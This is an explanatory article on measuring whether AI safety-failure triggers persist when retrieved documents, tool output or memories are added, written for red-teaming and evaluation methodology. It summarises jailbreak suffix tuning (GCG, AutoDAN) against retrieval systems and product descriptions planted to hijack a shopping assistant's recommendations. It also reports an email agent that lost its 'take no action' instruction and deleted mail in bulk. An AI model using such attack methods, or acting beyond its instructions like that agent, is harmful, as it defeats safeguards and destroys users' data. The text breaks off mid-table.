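# Reproducibility of AI failure triggers when test inputs are widened

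## What does it mean for a failure to reproduce when inputs are added?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People who test one for safety look for inputs that make it fail, for instance by revealing private data or deleting a file without being told to. Many of these test inputs are short and stand alone. In use, the model also reads documents, search results, output from other software and earlier parts of the conversation, any of which can change what it does. A failure reproduces under widened inputs if it still occurs about as often when this material is added.

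### Models, agents and judges

A model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the developer's standing instructions, external data and the message history as things a context can include.

Retrieval brings outside documents into the context. A search program takes the user's question, picks the best-matching documents from a collection and places them beside the question. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the response as r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q), where G is the model, i an instruction, D the documents, q the question, and ⊕ the template that joins them. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.)

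In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as one to look up a calendar or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns a result, which is added to the model's context. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that makes tool calls repeatedly, or in Anthropic's words, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes red teaming a bare model, which tries to elicit harmful text, from red teaming an agent, which tries to elicit harmful actions. For example, an agent can reply politely while it sends private data out through a tool call. A judge, which may be a person, a simple text match or a second model, marks each response as a failure or not. The attack success rate is the share of attempts marked as failures.

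### A trigger as a probability

Suppose an AI office assistant can read an employee's mail, draft replies and send them. A colleague writes to ask that the latest sales figures go to "the team". Two mailing lists have that name, and one includes people outside the company. In some runs the assistant picks the wrong list and sends a confidential file to outsiders. The example and all its numbers are invented.

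F denotes this failure, and x denotes the colleague's email. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same email can cause the failure on one run and not on the next. A tester therefore estimates the probability of F given x, written P(F | x). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) introduces the term elicitation probability for it. The tester samples many outputs for the same input and calculates the fraction that show the failure. If the assistant uses the wrong list in 40 of 100 runs, the estimate is 40%. The email is a failure trigger if it causes the failure at a higher rate than a comparable email without the ambiguous name.

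Now let c stand for further material. The widened input is x + c, its failure rate is P(F | x + c), and the persistence ratio compares the two rates:

persistence ratio = P(F | x + c) / P(F | x)

A ratio of 1 means the addition does not change the failure rate. A ratio of 0 means the failure never occurs with the addition present, and a ratio above 1 means it occurs more often than without the addition. The denominator has to come from same-context reruns, meaning many fresh runs of x with nothing added. It cannot come from the run in which the tester discovered the trigger, since the tester noticed the trigger only because that run failed.

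Both rates also have to count failures in the same way. Many red-teaming studies report the chance that at least one of K attempts works, which is 1 − (1 − p)^K when each attempt works independently with probability p. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Counting this way can hide most of an addition's effect. Suppose adding a document cuts the assistant's failure rate per run from 40% to 4%, a ratio of 0.1. If the tester instead counts "at least one failure in 50 runs", the rates become almost 100% and 87%, a ratio of about 0.87.

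Errors by the judge can also change the ratio. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as failures. An addition can change the FPR without changing α. For example, the true failure rate might be 30% and the judge might catch 90% of failures. If the FPR rises from 5% to 25% because the responses now quote the added documents, the measured rate rises from 30.5% to 44.5%, though the model fails no more often. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for security testing, describes a test program that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

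### Fixed, trigger-dependent and output-dependent additions

A fixed addition does not depend on the trigger or on what the model does. For example, every session with the office assistant might begin with the company's two-page style guide. A tester can put the same guide in front of any email, so c is one known text, and any change in the failure rate is easy to attribute to it.

An addition is trigger-dependent when the trigger itself determines what is added. Suppose the assistant searches the mail archive for messages that resemble the new email. The request for sales figures brings up older messages about sales figures, which might include a warning that one of the lists has outside members, or a message in which a colleague used that list and nobody objected. Here c is a function of x, so a tester who rewords the email may also change the addition. An and colleagues ran into this problem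 when they tuned adversarial prompts against a given set of retrieved documents, because the finished prompts could retrieve different documents.

An output-dependent addition is text that depends on what the model has already done. For example, the assistant looks up the recipients in the address book before it sends anything. A search for "team" returns both lists with their members, while a search for "sales team" returns only one. The mail server may then return a notice that a recipient is outside the company. Each run generates its own c, so a tester has no single text to paste in, and P(F | x + c) becomes an average over the runs that the whole system can produce.

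Most real assistants receive all of these at once. The notation x + c is also accurate only if x is still present after the addition, and it isn't always. When a context nears its size limit, many agents use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and continues from the summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later.

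Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described a case of this in a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Yue had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until told. This worked on a small test inbox for weeks (Goldman, 2026). According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting mail in bulk. If this diagnosis of a single run is right, the number of added emails caused the failure, regardless of their content.

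### Four possible results

When c is added to x, the failure may persist. The addition may instead mask it, as when the archived warning leads the assistant to the right list. The failure may also change into another one, as when the assistant sees two lists, sends nothing, and tells the employee that the figures have gone out. Or an email that causes no trouble alone may cause a failure once c is added. A judge that checks only for the wrong recipient will mistake a changed failure for masking, and so count the false report of sending as a success for safety.

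The table gives invented rates for the office assistant. "Alone" means the email with nothing added.

| Email | Addition | Wrong list, alone | Wrong list, with addition | Persistence ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Style guide (fixed) | 40% | 38% | 0.95 | Persists |
| Ambiguous | Archived warning about the list (trigger-dependent) | 40% | 4% | 0.10 | Masked |
| Ambiguous | Archived message that used the list (trigger-dependent) | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | Persists, more often |
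| Ambiguous | Address-book results (output-dependent) | 40% | 2%, plus 30% false reports of sending | 0.05 | Changes into another failure |
| Ordinary | Archived message that used the list (trigger-dependent) | 0% | 25% | Undefined | Appears only with the addition |

With these rates, adding input can make the failure either more or less likely, depending on what is added. An average can hide both effects. If half the company's employees have the warning in their archives and the other half have the message that used the list, the mean failure rate is 37%, which gives a ratio of about 0.93. A tester who looked only at the mean might conclude that searching the archive has almost no effect.

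The persistence ratio combines the effect of the trigger with the effect of the addition. With the archived message present, an ordinary email goes to the wrong list in 25% of runs, and the ambiguous email does so in 70%. The ambiguity therefore raises the failure rate by 45 percentage points, close to the 40-point increase it causes without the archived message. To separate the two effects, a tester needs four failure rates, for the trigger and for an ordinary input, each with and without the addition.

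Both general rules have some support in the literature. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) describes the conventional expectation that retrieval makes a model safer because documents ground its answers. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns, in its discussion of systems with several agents, that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in more complex ones.

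In tests, adding inputs has made some failures more common and stopped others from reproducing. Indira Saravanan and Fraser put harmful questions to five open models. Unsafe answers were most common when one of the supplied documents contained the answer, and least common when the documents were random and harmless. Documents on the right topic but without the answer raised the rate for some models but not others. An and colleagues found that adding retrieval raised the share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 0.3% to 9.2%, but adversarial prompts that worked without retrieval failed with it. The retrieval setting also used a different instruction, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the documents and the new instruction.

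In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed both masking and new failures in the same system. Some attacks that worked on the bare model failed inside an agent, while others achieved goals inside the agent that no attack had achieved on the bare model. The new failures may be partly due to a longer search, which ran for five rounds at each of 29 points in the agent's work, compared with four rounds per goal on the bare model.

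### Other models and repeated experiments

Whether a trigger works on another model is a separate question. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which a tester builds on the target system itself, from transfer attacks, which a tester builds on one system and tries on another. A transfer test changes the model and can leave the input as it was, whereas measuring the persistence ratio involves changing the input while keeping the model and its settings fixed. A trigger can work in one test and fail in the other. For example, an email that misleads every assistant on the market might mislead none of them once the archived warning is in the context.

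Repeating a published experiment is a different kind of test, which aims to keep everything the same and see whether the findings hold. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had reported that some settings for the randomness of a model's output make the model more vulnerable. They ran 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, while the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as randomness increased. They attributed the earlier study's gain to random settings combined with many attempts. This corrects the interpretation of the earlier study but doesn't show how the same prompts would fare with a retrieved document added to the input.

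### Judging a report and checking a fix

A company that receives reports of failures needs a rule for which ones to act on. OpenAI (2026) set one when it announced its Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting safety problems. For reports that an attacker's text can hijack a user's agent, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement does not specify the context in which to measure that rate. The office email involves no attacker, but if the same threshold were applied to it, the result would depend on what each office's archive contained. With the email alone, the failure would fall short at 40%. If the archive also held the message that used the list, the failure would qualify at 70%. If it held the warning instead, the rate would be 4% and the report would look false.

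Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard report form to make flaws easier to reproduce and sort. A report on an agent's failure is of limited use unless it includes the documents and tool results the model had read before it failed.

Rare failures also make fixes hard to verify. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends regression tests, which are tasks that an agent already handles and should keep passing almost every time. Suppose a developer tells the office assistant to check every recipient, turns the old failure into a regression test, and runs it 20 times in an office whose archive contains the warning. All 20 runs pass, but this is weak evidence that the fix works. The unrepaired assistant failed there in only 4% of runs, so it would also have passed all 20 with a probability of 0.96^20, or about 44%.

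The email alone is a much stronger test, since the unrepaired assistant would pass 20 runs in a row only about once in 27,000 tries. But passing it doesn't show whether the new assistant still works when the archive includes a message in which a colleague uses the wrong list, an example that competes with the new instruction. To find out, the developer has to run the old and new assistants with that message present and compare their failure rates.

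## How can an effect of added input be told apart from chance?

Suppose a trigger makes a model fail once, but the model doesn't fail when the tester adds a document and runs the trigger again. The document may have masked the failure, but the same result is also common when a document has no effect. If a trigger causes a failure in half of all runs, with or without the document, a quarter of all pairs of runs will show a failure followed by no failure.

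### Variation between identical runs

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so a new seed gives a new set of random choices.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the result of many samples 92.5% of the time, but the model refused most of the requests consistently, which raises the agreement rate. Labels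 were less stable for requests that a model complied with more often, which are the requests that a search for failure triggers collects.

At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, including GPT-4o, ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Longer outputs were less stable. A small Llama model run on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations gave repeatable results.

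Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this variation to how servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together, in groups whose size depends on how busy it is. The group size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Occasionally this changes which token is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. The lab requested 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When it changed the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were the same.

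LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program that serves models. The mode is about 34% slower on average and can repeat a run even above temperature 0 if the user supplies the same seed. In *Vosti* (2026), Qin, Du and colleagues tested this mode and a similar one in vLLM, another such program. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations reproduced the model's token scores exactly in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches, including some when the server reused stored calculations from an earlier request. The team then built an engine with a machine-checked proof of repeatability, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

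Repeating a run exactly helps a developer study a single failure, but it doesn't give a failure rate. With a fixed seed, each input always produces the same output. Adding a document changes the input, so the output may change even if the document is unrelated to the failure. To compare failure rates, a tester still has to run the input with and without the document, using many seeds for each.

Agents add further variation because each early difference changes what they read and do next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. Runs of the same agent on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of tokens. Across ten identical passes through all 500 problems, the share solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread.

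### Selection in the search for triggers

A search keeps the triggers that worked, including some that worked by luck. In this invented example, a tester tries 1,000 candidates once each and then reruns the successful ones with nothing added.

| Candidates | True success rate | Successes on the first try | Successes when those are rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 weak | 5% | 45 | 2.25 |
| 100 strong | 60% | 60 | 36 |
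| All 1,000 | 10.5% | 105 | 38.25 |

The 105 survivors all worked the first time, but on the rerun they work only about 36% of the time (38.25/105), even though neither the model nor the triggers have changed. If the tester had added a harmless document before the rerun and compared the result with the first run, the document would have seemed to suppress almost two thirds of the failures. The right baseline is the same-context rerun rate of 36%, which gives a persistence ratio of 1. The same caution applies whenever a tester moves successful triggers to a new setting, as Wicaksono and colleagues did when they took prompts that had worked on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and reused them inside an agent.

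The tester could keep only the triggers that succeed twice. About 38 would remain, and they would work in about 57% of further runs. But this rule would discard 64 of the 100 strong triggers, and the second run could no longer serve as the baseline because it was used for selection. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, compared lenient and strict selection on a small set of attack prompts. When success required ten harmful verdicts in a row, prompts selected for ten successes did 12 to 30 percentage points better than prompts kept after one.

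Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured it in a different kind of search, in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps whichever version scores best on a small test. The final version's test score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

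They also derive the expected size of the bias for the best of K candidates, assuming normal distributions and fresh test questions:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, apart from any error they all share, and h² is the share of σ² that reflects real differences between candidates. κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. Suppose 16 triggers have true rates around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester runs each one 10 times. The sampling error is about 15.5 points, so σ is 18.4 points and h² is 0.29, and the best trigger's measured rate is on average 23 points too high. With 100 runs each, the overstatement falls to about 4 points.

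The bias is reversed if the triggers were found with the addition present. They then cause failures less often on any rerun, so comparing the discovery runs with fresh runs of the trigger alone makes the addition look more harmful than it is. To account for selection, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested assistants that store memories of earlier tasks on two sets of inputs: a random sample of ordinary requests, and requests that had caused a violation in a pilot run. Violations rose in both sets as memories accumulated, though at lower rates in the random sample, so selection alone does not explain the trend.

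### Comparing different numbers of tries

The chance of at least one success in k tries, 1 − (1 − p)^k, grows quickly even for weak triggers:

| Rate per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a trigger causes a failure in 40% of tries alone and 10% of tries inside an agent. A tester who tries it once alone and ten times inside the agent has a 40% chance of seeing the failure alone and a 65% chance of seeing it at least once inside the agent. If the tester compares those two figures, they will wrongly conclude that the agent makes the failure more common, when the rate per try has fallen by three quarters.

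Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method had far more attempts than the other. A paper had reported an 89% success rate for its own method on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for an older method, but the older method had one response per prompt, while the new one could use the best of 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent 160 unaltered prompts from another study to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best specialised attack in that study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

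The formula applies to one trigger at a time, and using an average rate in it can give badly wrong answers. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of problems per attempt. If it had that chance on every problem, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some problems reliably and others almost never. Rates can vary just as much between triggers, so a tester should record the rate for each one.

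### The four-cell design

To separate the effect of a trigger from the effect of added input, the tester runs all four combinations, with and without each. The table below shows invented counts for the office assistant, where the added input is a long thread of old messages and each cell covers 100 fresh runs.

| Input | Failures without the thread | Failures with the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 60 | 40 |
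| Ordinary email | 10 | 15 |

Without the thread, the trigger raises the failure rate by 50 points over the ordinary email. With the thread, it raises the rate by 25 points. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

interaction = (40% − 15%) − (60% − 10%) = −25 points

So the thread halves the trigger's effect and makes failures slightly more common on the ordinary email. The tester should alternate between the four cells so that a change in server load or an unannounced model update doesn't affect only one of them.

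An interaction also depends on whether the rates are compared by difference or by ratio. Suppose an addition raises the trigger's rate from 40% to 60% and the ordinary input's rate from 10% to 20%. The difference grows from 30 to 40 percentage points, but the ratio falls from four to three. Both comparisons are correct, so the tester should choose one before looking at the results.

Comparing one pair of outputs per trigger, one with the addition and one without, is a weak substitute for this design. If an addition does nothing and each run fails 40% of the time, 24% of pairs will still show a failure only with the addition. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used such pairs but also required the unsafe content to be traceable to the stored memories, which should exclude many coincidences.

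### Confidence intervals and the number of runs

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Larsen used Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula when samples are small or rates are near 0% or 100%. One success in one run gives an interval of 21% to 100%, six in 10 gives 31% to 83%, and 60 in 100 gives 50% to 69%. These intervals apply only to fresh runs, not to the run in which a search found the trigger.

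In the example above, the fall from 60% to 40% has an interval of about 6 to 34 points. The persistence ratio is 0.67, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.89, and the interaction of −25 points has an interval of −41 to −9. The interaction is less precise than the fall because it combines the errors of four rates.

Before testing, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each condition to detect a change from p₁ to p₂:

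n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 60% to 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 runs per condition. A slightly more conservative version of the formula gives 97. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 385 runs per condition, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. When all four rates are near 50%, detecting an interaction of 20 points takes about 196 runs per cell, or almost 800 in total.

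With only 20 runs per condition, a test would detect the fall from 60% to 40% about a quarter of the time. When it did, the observed fall would be too large, because only a difference of about 30 points or more is significant at that sample size. A researcher who publishes only significant results would therefore overstate the effect, which is the same selection problem applied to whole experiments.

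A hundred runs of one trigger also give no information about other triggers. To draw a conclusion about a whole class, the tester needs many triggers, and the confidence interval has to reflect the differences between them. One way to do this is to randomly resample whole triggers many times, keeping each trigger's runs with and without the addition together, and recalculate the result each time.

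### Judge error that depends on the addition

More runs reduce random error but not a judge's systematic errors. Even a judge that is equally accurate in both conditions can create a false difference. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and a judge correctly labels 80% of the outputs from each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures in one system and raises more false alarms in the other.

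Al-Tawaha and colleagues provide real figures for added input, in this case stored memories. They compared the labels from their judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with human labels on 855 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair answered the same request, one with the memories and one without.

| | Without memory | With memory | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20.2 points |
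| Unsafe according to human labels | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11.0 points |
| Safe responses that the judge marked unsafe | 4.5% | 16.5% | 12.0 points |

Memory did make the assistants less safe, but almost half of the rise the judge reported was judge error. In one case the judge flagged a response for leaking a patient's data, when the patient's name appeared only in the stored memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors don't depend on how much memory has accumulated and so cannot explain the rise over time. That argument doesn't apply to the comparison between memory and no memory, where the false-positive rate more than tripled.

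*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that uses a sample of responses with human labels:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the TPR, and specificity is 1 − FPR. The tester has to estimate both from the condition being corrected. In the memory study, using the no-memory labels to correct both conditions would put the rise at 22 points, further from the human figure than the uncorrected 20.

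Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case when comparing two models on biology questions. Applying a shared correction to both models produced a confident estimate that ranked the more accurate model below the other. Fiedler recommends reporting J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each side of a comparison. If J is low or differs between the sides, the corrected comparison is unreliable. In the memory study, J was 0.91 without memory and 0.82 with it.

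Transcript length can affect a judge too, but the direction of the effect varies. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a benchmark in which measured success rates fell as the models' outputs got longer. They suspect the judge caused the drop, since extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless. In *ObjexMT* (2025), six models had to identify the hidden aim of an attack from a transcript, and all six were more accurate on longer transcripts. A tester can check for this by giving the judge the same responses with and without the added material and counting how many verdicts change.

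Hiding the additions from the judge can also hide the evidence of a failure. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into correct runs of agents that work with medical records. Showing judges the record system's actual replies improved their score for telling faulty runs from correct ones by 0.39, but showing them the agent's reasoning did not improve it overall.

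A high detection rate can also be misleading. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a judge that saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of runs with four types of fault, none of which changed the reply. Because the judge saw the same input for each faulty run and its clean original, it would have flagged the originals equally often. Subtracting the flag rate on clean originals shows that the judge was not detecting the faults.

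When a failure has an exact definition, such as a file sent to an outside address, ordinary code can check for it. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge model missed 12 of 27 safety violations that rule-based checks of tool calls had caught, even when it received the full logs.

Judges are also models, so their verdicts can vary between runs. Monteuuis and colleagues found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when ten verdicts had to agree instead of one. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so it came from the judge. This setting makes verdicts more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

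### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only quantities with the same definition, check that complying with the test prompts would really be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. For a test of added input, the judge's accuracy should also be separate for runs with and without the addition. A reader who wants to check the result needs the following details:

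- how many candidates the search tried, how it chose the triggers, and whether the reported rates come from fresh runs
- the added material, or the procedure that generated it
- the number of runs and failures in each of the four cells, for each trigger
- whether a success means one success in one try, at least one in k, or all k
- the model version, temperature, seeds and serving software
- the judge, its settings, what it could see, and its sensitivity and specificity in each condition
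- confidence intervals for the persistence ratio and the interaction

Testers should also keep a detailed record of every run. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

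## Do triggers survive when retrieved documents are added?

Whether a trigger survives depends on its type. In tests by An and colleagues, adding retrieved documents made unsafe answers to plain harmful questions more common, but prompts that a program had tuned to overcome a model's safety training mostly stopped working.

### Plain harmful questions

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Mistral. For each question, they retrieved the five best matches from about 20 million Wikipedia passages using BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The model Llama Guard 2 judged the answers and agreed with a second judge model 85% of the time.

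For Llama-3-8B, the rise from 0.3% to 9.2% corresponds to about 17 unsafe answers without documents and about 514 with them. Even if all 17 failures persisted, at least 96% of the failures with documents were on questions the model had handled safely without them. A tester who reran only the original failures with documents added would have found at most about 17 of the 514.

Harmful documents were not the main cause, since only 5.3% of the retrieved passages contained an unsafe answer to the question, and the model still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the documents were safe. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase, but wrote it when given five harmless passages, one of them about Spitfire pilots in the Second World War. Most of its advice came from its own knowledge, although it was told to use only the documents. A single document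 was enough to change the models' behaviour, and adding more generally made unsafe answers more common.

Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, seemed unaffected by retrieval. To find out why, An and colleagues gave all eleven models 445 harmless questions with passages containing the answers. Gemma answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it failed to find the relevant information in the passages. The other models answered at least 63% correctly and refused less than 5%. Gemma seemed safe because it read documents poorly, so a version that read them better could have been less safe.

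Indira Saravanan and Fraser later counted these refusals separately from refusals on safety grounds. Refusals for lack of information became more common when the documents were on the right topic but lacked the answer, and more common still when the documents were random. The newer Gemma-3-12B answered 90% of harmless questions correctly when a document contained the answer. It answered 26% of harmful questions correctly with no documents, 2% with random documents and 75% when one document contained the answer. Random documents can therefore hide a failure that returns when the search finds a better match.

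### Tuned prompts

For their red-teaming test, An and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and a less safe model, Mistral-V0.3. For each model they chose 50 harmful questions that it refused both with and without documents. Two programs, GCG and AutoDAN, searched for a suffix that, when added to the question, would make the model comply. Both build the suffix in small steps, using the model's internal calculations to predict which tokens will help. GCG's suffixes are unreadable, while AutoDAN's look more like ordinary text. Each program ran five times per question, making 250 attempts per program on each model.

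| Documents during tuning | Documents during the test | Result on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | High success rate |
| None | Retrieved with the tuned prompt | Most attempts fail, however many documents there are |
| Five, retrieved with the original question | The same five | High success rate |
| Five, retrieved with the original question | Retrieved with the tuned prompt | Lower success rate, but better than for prompts tuned without documents |

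AutoDAN's prompts survived the added documents slightly better than GCG's. Mistral-V0.3 showed the same pattern with smaller drops.

The high success rates in the table come from the tuning itself, so selection may have inflated them. But this applies to both sets of prompts, so it doesn't explain why those tuned with documents did better in the final test. One likely reason is that both programs tune prompts to make the model begin its reply with a particular phrase. The models begin their replies differently when they have documents, so An and colleagues had to choose a different phrase for each setting.

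### Why tuning with frozen documents only partly helps

Since the retrieved documents depend on the question, the formula r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q) becomes:

r = G(i ⊕ D(q) ⊕ q)

D(q) is the set of documents that the search returns for q. Because q appears twice, a change to the prompt affects the model both through the words it reads and through the documents that come with them. With a suffix s, this leads to a mismatch:

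1. The tester searches with the original question and gets D(q).
2. The program keeps these documents frozen and looks for a suffix that works in G(i ⊕ D(q) ⊕ (q + s)).
3. In use, the system searches with the whole prompt, so the model's response is G(i ⊕ D(q + s) ⊕ (q + s)).
4. If D(q + s) differs from D(q), the model reads the suffix alongside documents that played no part in the tuning.

With BM25, a small change to the query can change which documents are retrieved. BM25 scores a document by adding up points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. Adding a word to the query raises the score of every document that contains it and leaves the other scores unchanged. Suppose the office assistant retrieves the five old messages that best match an email about sales figures. The fifth scores 9.0 and the sixth 8.6. The tester adds the word "urgent", which is worth 0.7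 points and appears only in the sixth message. That message now scores 9.3 and replaces the fifth, which may have been the warning about the mailing list.

Dense retrievers, another type of search program, convert the query and each document into lists of numbers and compare the lists. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, reworded harmless questions and measured how often each type of search still found the right documents. BM25 did worse than dense retrievers when redundant words were added, but better when there were typing errors. A more formal tone had the least effect on both. An and colleagues used only BM25, so the drop they found might be smaller with a dense retriever, though an unreadable suffix is very different from a few redundant words.

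A tester can separate the two effects by giving the search program one version of the prompt and the model another. These rates are invented:

| Prompt used for the search | Prompt the model reads | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0% |
| Original | Tuned | 60% |
| Tuned | Tuned | 20% |
| Tuned | Original | 5% |

The prompt is the same in both rows, so the fall from 60% to 20% is due only to the change of documents. The new documents cause a few failures even without the suffix (last row).

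### Three possible remedies

An and colleagues propose three ways to tune prompts for systems with retrieval, but did not test them.

The most direct approach is to repeat the search after every tuning step, so that the documents always match the current prompt. This is slow, because a GCG run in An and colleagues' test had 1,000 steps and would need 1,000 searches. They also warn that the process may never settle, because each new suffix can bring in documents for which it no longer works. At each step, the program compares hundreds of candidate suffixes, and with five documents in every prompt this used more memory than their graphics card had. They solved this by processing the shared text once for all candidates, but they would have to redo that processing whenever the documents changed.

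A tester could instead penalise suffixes that change the search results. The frozen documents would then stay close to the real ones, but the program would reject some suffixes that work, including any that work because they bring in different documents.

The third proposal is to tune one suffix against many sets of documents, hoping it will also work with new ones. The program then has to check each candidate against every set, and it may discard suffixes that work very well with only a few sets.

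### Triggers planted in documents

Frozen documents cause a similar problem when the trigger is in a document instead of the user's question. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, studied text that sellers could add to a product description to make a shopping assistant recommend it. Earlier studies had placed the altered description directly in the model's context. In a real system, it first has to get through the search and usually a reranker, a second program that reorders the results and passes on only the best:

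P(success) = P(found by the search) × P(kept by the reranker, if found) × P(recommended, if kept)

A frozen test treats the first two probabilities as 1. Yin and colleagues put the altered descriptions back into the product collection and ran the whole process, with Qwen3-8B as both the reranker and the assistant. They tested seven methods of altering a description on 800 targets each. When the original description had ranked tenth, the search failed to return the altered one in about 20% of cases. The method that orders the model to ignore its task was the strongest with frozen documents, but the search returned only 59% of its descriptions. Methods that resemble GCG succeeded less than 2% of the time in the full process. Text written with the help of a language model remained effective, though less so than in the frozen test.

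Chang, Bao and colleagues found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that ordinary queries rarely retrieve planted text unless the attacker has optimised it for retrieval. Searches returned optimised text almost every time, across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models. A frozen test therefore greatly overstates the danger from unoptimised text, but is close to correct for optimised text.

### Newer models

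Later studies have mostly used plain harmful requests. For tuned prompts, the evidence still comes mainly from the two models that An and colleagues tested, both released in 2024.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, included the address of a web page in the request, so the wording no longer affected which page the model read. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real pages and rated each page's relevance and its stance, from opposing the harmful act to enabling it. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered the requests, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

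| Condition | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.80 |
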